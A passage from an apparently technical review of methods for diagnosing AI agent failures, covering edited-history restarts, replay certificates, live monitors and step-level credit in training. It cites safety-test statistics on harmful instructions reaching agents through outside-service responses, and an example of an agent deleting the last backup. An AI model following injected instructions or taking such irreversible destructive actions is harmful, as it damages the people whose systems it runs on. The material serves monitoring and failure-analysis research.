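In November 2026, Pakhomov and Nijkamp proposed a standard for reporting a related claim, that an agent failed because of something in its history. Usually a person or a language model makes this claim after reading a recording of the finished run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a reader cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it by reading alone. They want researchers to restore a state from the middle of the run, change only the suspected part of the history, and let the same agent continue.

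They name four kinds of change:

- repairing errors in the history
- attributing the same text to a different source, such as a tool instead of the agent
- replacing the history with harmless text of the same length
- inserting an error that was not there.

The researcher must also report a "replay certificate", the measured rate at which restored runs agree with a separately executed reference run. A claim about one particular run requires exact agreement, while a claim about success rates requires agreement within a margin set in advance.

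In the example, one might claim that run A could recover because its agent had printed the flags. To test this, the analyst would restore run A after step 12, replace the printed flags with irrelevant output of the same length, and restart the agent 20 times. A success rate near zero, compared with 12 out of 20 for the unedited history, would support the claim. The edited situation is realistic because it resembles run B. However, Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that repairing an error in the history while leaving its damage in the environment can create a combination that no real run would reach.

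Their first piece of evidence shows how labels can mislead. They analysed 24,000 recordings from agent safety tests and asked how harmful instructions had reached the agents. Of the successful attacks they could classify, 84.9% had come through responses from outside services, but 84.6% of all the classified tasks used that route. After adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data do not show that the route mattered. The second is their snapshot experiment, in which restored copies agreed with one another but often not with the original run. This directly supports the demand for a separate reference run.

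They also cite experiments in which changing the history or environment made a large difference. In one, models corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or a memory than when it appeared to come from their own reasoning. In another, coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each task began with a correct repository, but 36.5% when they inherited the results of their own earlier work.

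The proposal remains largely untested, and neither of the two measurements applies the standard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp designed an experiment with eight versions of the history but have not run it, and they calculate that its main part could detect only differences of about 8 to 10 percentage points or larger. The design changes only the agent's own text, so it would not cover the test with the printed flags, which are tool output. The snapshot experiment used a fixed program instead of a language model, so it does not show how often imperfect restoration changes what a real agent does.

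Their survey of earlier work is also weak evidence. Two language models classified 41 papers on agent failures. One model found a single paper that restored a working state in the middle of a run and continued the same agent, and the other found three. Both models read only summaries, so they may have missed others.

The standard overlaps with the seven items mainly on faithful restoration and repeated runs. It does not require a merging rule or a class of policies beyond the agent itself, because it concerns why an agent acted as it did, not whether the agent could still succeed. Showing that run B was lost after step 12 requires restarts, and showing that it was lost because the agent had not printed the flags also requires an edited history.

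### Choosing a method for the purpose

A live warning has to arrive before the agent's next action, so there is no time for hundreds of restarts. A fitted chain is fast enough. In the household tasks, Wang and colleagues' model checker took 430 milliseconds per decision on average, but the monitor needed less than 50 milliseconds, even with 32 states, when the values were calculated in advance. Defining the states took about 200 lines of code. The threshold needs testing on ordinary runs, and adjusting it cannot make up for a poor choice of states. For example, with the pooled value of 0.30, a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would raise an alarm in both runs, and one with a threshold of 0.2 in neither. For known irreversible actions, a simple rule may work better, such as requiring approval before the agent deletes the last backup.

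Intervening in a live run based on a language model's reading of it is risky. Shen and colleagues mixed 10 successful runs in with the failures, and GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each reported a mistake in 8 of them. A human annotator reported a mistake in only one.

Restarts are the best choice for diagnosing a run afterwards if the analyst can restore the state. The point of no return is a better target than the single most damaging step, because it depends on a stated bound rather than a comparison between several similar falls. Starting the search at a judge's label reduces the number of restarts only slightly, from an average of 276 to 255 in simulations by Shen and colleagues.

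*Returning to Development States* (2026) concludes that simpler records than full snapshots, along with fresh attempts, are often enough for coding tasks whose progress is held in files. Full snapshots are more useful when progress is held in databases, running services or installed software, as in the column task.

To compare agents, the analyst should start all of them from the same restored states, with the same context and number of remaining steps. Each state should have a known repair that the agents could find. Run A's state would test whether an agent thinks to look for the flags in its context. Run B's state would not help distinguish the agents, because nearly all of them would score zero.

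Training needs values for many steps, so hashing or similarity is usually the practical choice. Yao and colleagues think restarting from every state would take too much computation. With eight runs of 30 steps and seven extra continuations from each state, a single task would need 1,680 continuations. Building their graph and calculating the values took 0.43% of the training time. Their small model reached a 97.4% success rate on ALFWorld, compared with 72.8% for a method that gives every step of a run the same credit. The method in *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026), which also merges identical states but scores them by their distance to success, reached 92.7%. Yao and colleagues took both comparison figures from earlier papers, and their method differs from the others in more than the graph.

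Wrong merges still affect training. If runs A and B share a state, its value is about 0.5, so deleting the backup in run B looks much less harmful than it was.
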